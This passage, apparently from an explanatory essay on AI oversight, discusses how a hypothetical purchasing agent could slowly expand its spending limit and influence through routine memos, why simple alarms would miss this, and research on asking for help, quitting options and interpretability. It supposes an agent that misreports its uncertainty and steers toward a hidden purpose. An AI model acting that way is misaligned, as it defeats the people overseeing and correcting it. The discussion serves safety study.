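The simple rules that did best in CoinRun would also fail. The purchasing agent may be sure what to do, since writing a memo or an order is routine. It does not get stuck either, so a rule that asks for help when a job drags on would probably not stop it. A misaligned agent would also probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, as Plaut accepts. He intends his method to help train an agent to cooperate, not to catch one that won't.

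An alarm could measure accumulated change instead. Suppose the agent's spending limit rises by 5% a month. A rule that flags any monthly rise above 10% will never trigger an alarm, but after two years the limit will be more than three times its original level. Comparing the limit with its original level would catch this. Tracking how many departments depend on the agent, or how many of its decisions a person still checks, would also reveal accumulated change.

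Someone has to choose what to record, though, and decide which changes are acceptable. A growing company might triple its purchasing in two years for good reasons. The alarm would alert managers to the change, but they would still have to work out whether the agent had steered it towards a purpose of its own.

The best mathematical result for Plaut's approach depends on a similar choice. Most learning methods with guarantees work by trying things out, which is disastrous if one mistake can be permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent can still learn safely if it can ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and apply the answers to similar ones. Over time, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's and its requests for help become rare.

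The guarantee requires the agent to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. What the agent learns in one situation must also carry over to situations that are similar by this measure. If the measure compares only the wording of requests, asking for access in January is very similar to asking for it in December. If it also includes everything the agent has gained control of in between, the two requests are very different, and the agent should ask the mentor about the second one. The proof does not show how to find a measure that gets this right, so it leaves open how much detail the description of a situation should include.

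Asking about consequences may be more promising than asking about familiarity. Plaut describes an experiment in which Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one version, the instructions required a model to quit if it could not rule out harm from its next action or needed more information to act safely. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40, while average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The researchers did not test a safety reminder without the option to quit, so the improvement may have come more from the reminder than from the option.

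A model can follow such an instruction even in a completely familiar situation, because the instruction is about what an action might lead to. An honest purchasing agent could stop at step 7 and point out that a shorter report would leave nobody checking its new spending limit. To notice this, it would have to look several months back and some way ahead, as an agent with a harmful plan would already have done.

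The purpose behind a plan may give developers another way to detect it. The CoinRun agent's network seems to have left out the coin because the agent never needed it. But an agent that chose its memos partly to gain control would need some internal representation of that control to choose between them. Researchers who knew how to find such a representation could look for it while the agent was doing routine work, even if the memos were ordinary. Carlsmith regards tools for reading a model's internal workings as a serious hope, but he doubts that they are close to being thorough enough for people to be confident they have missed nothing.
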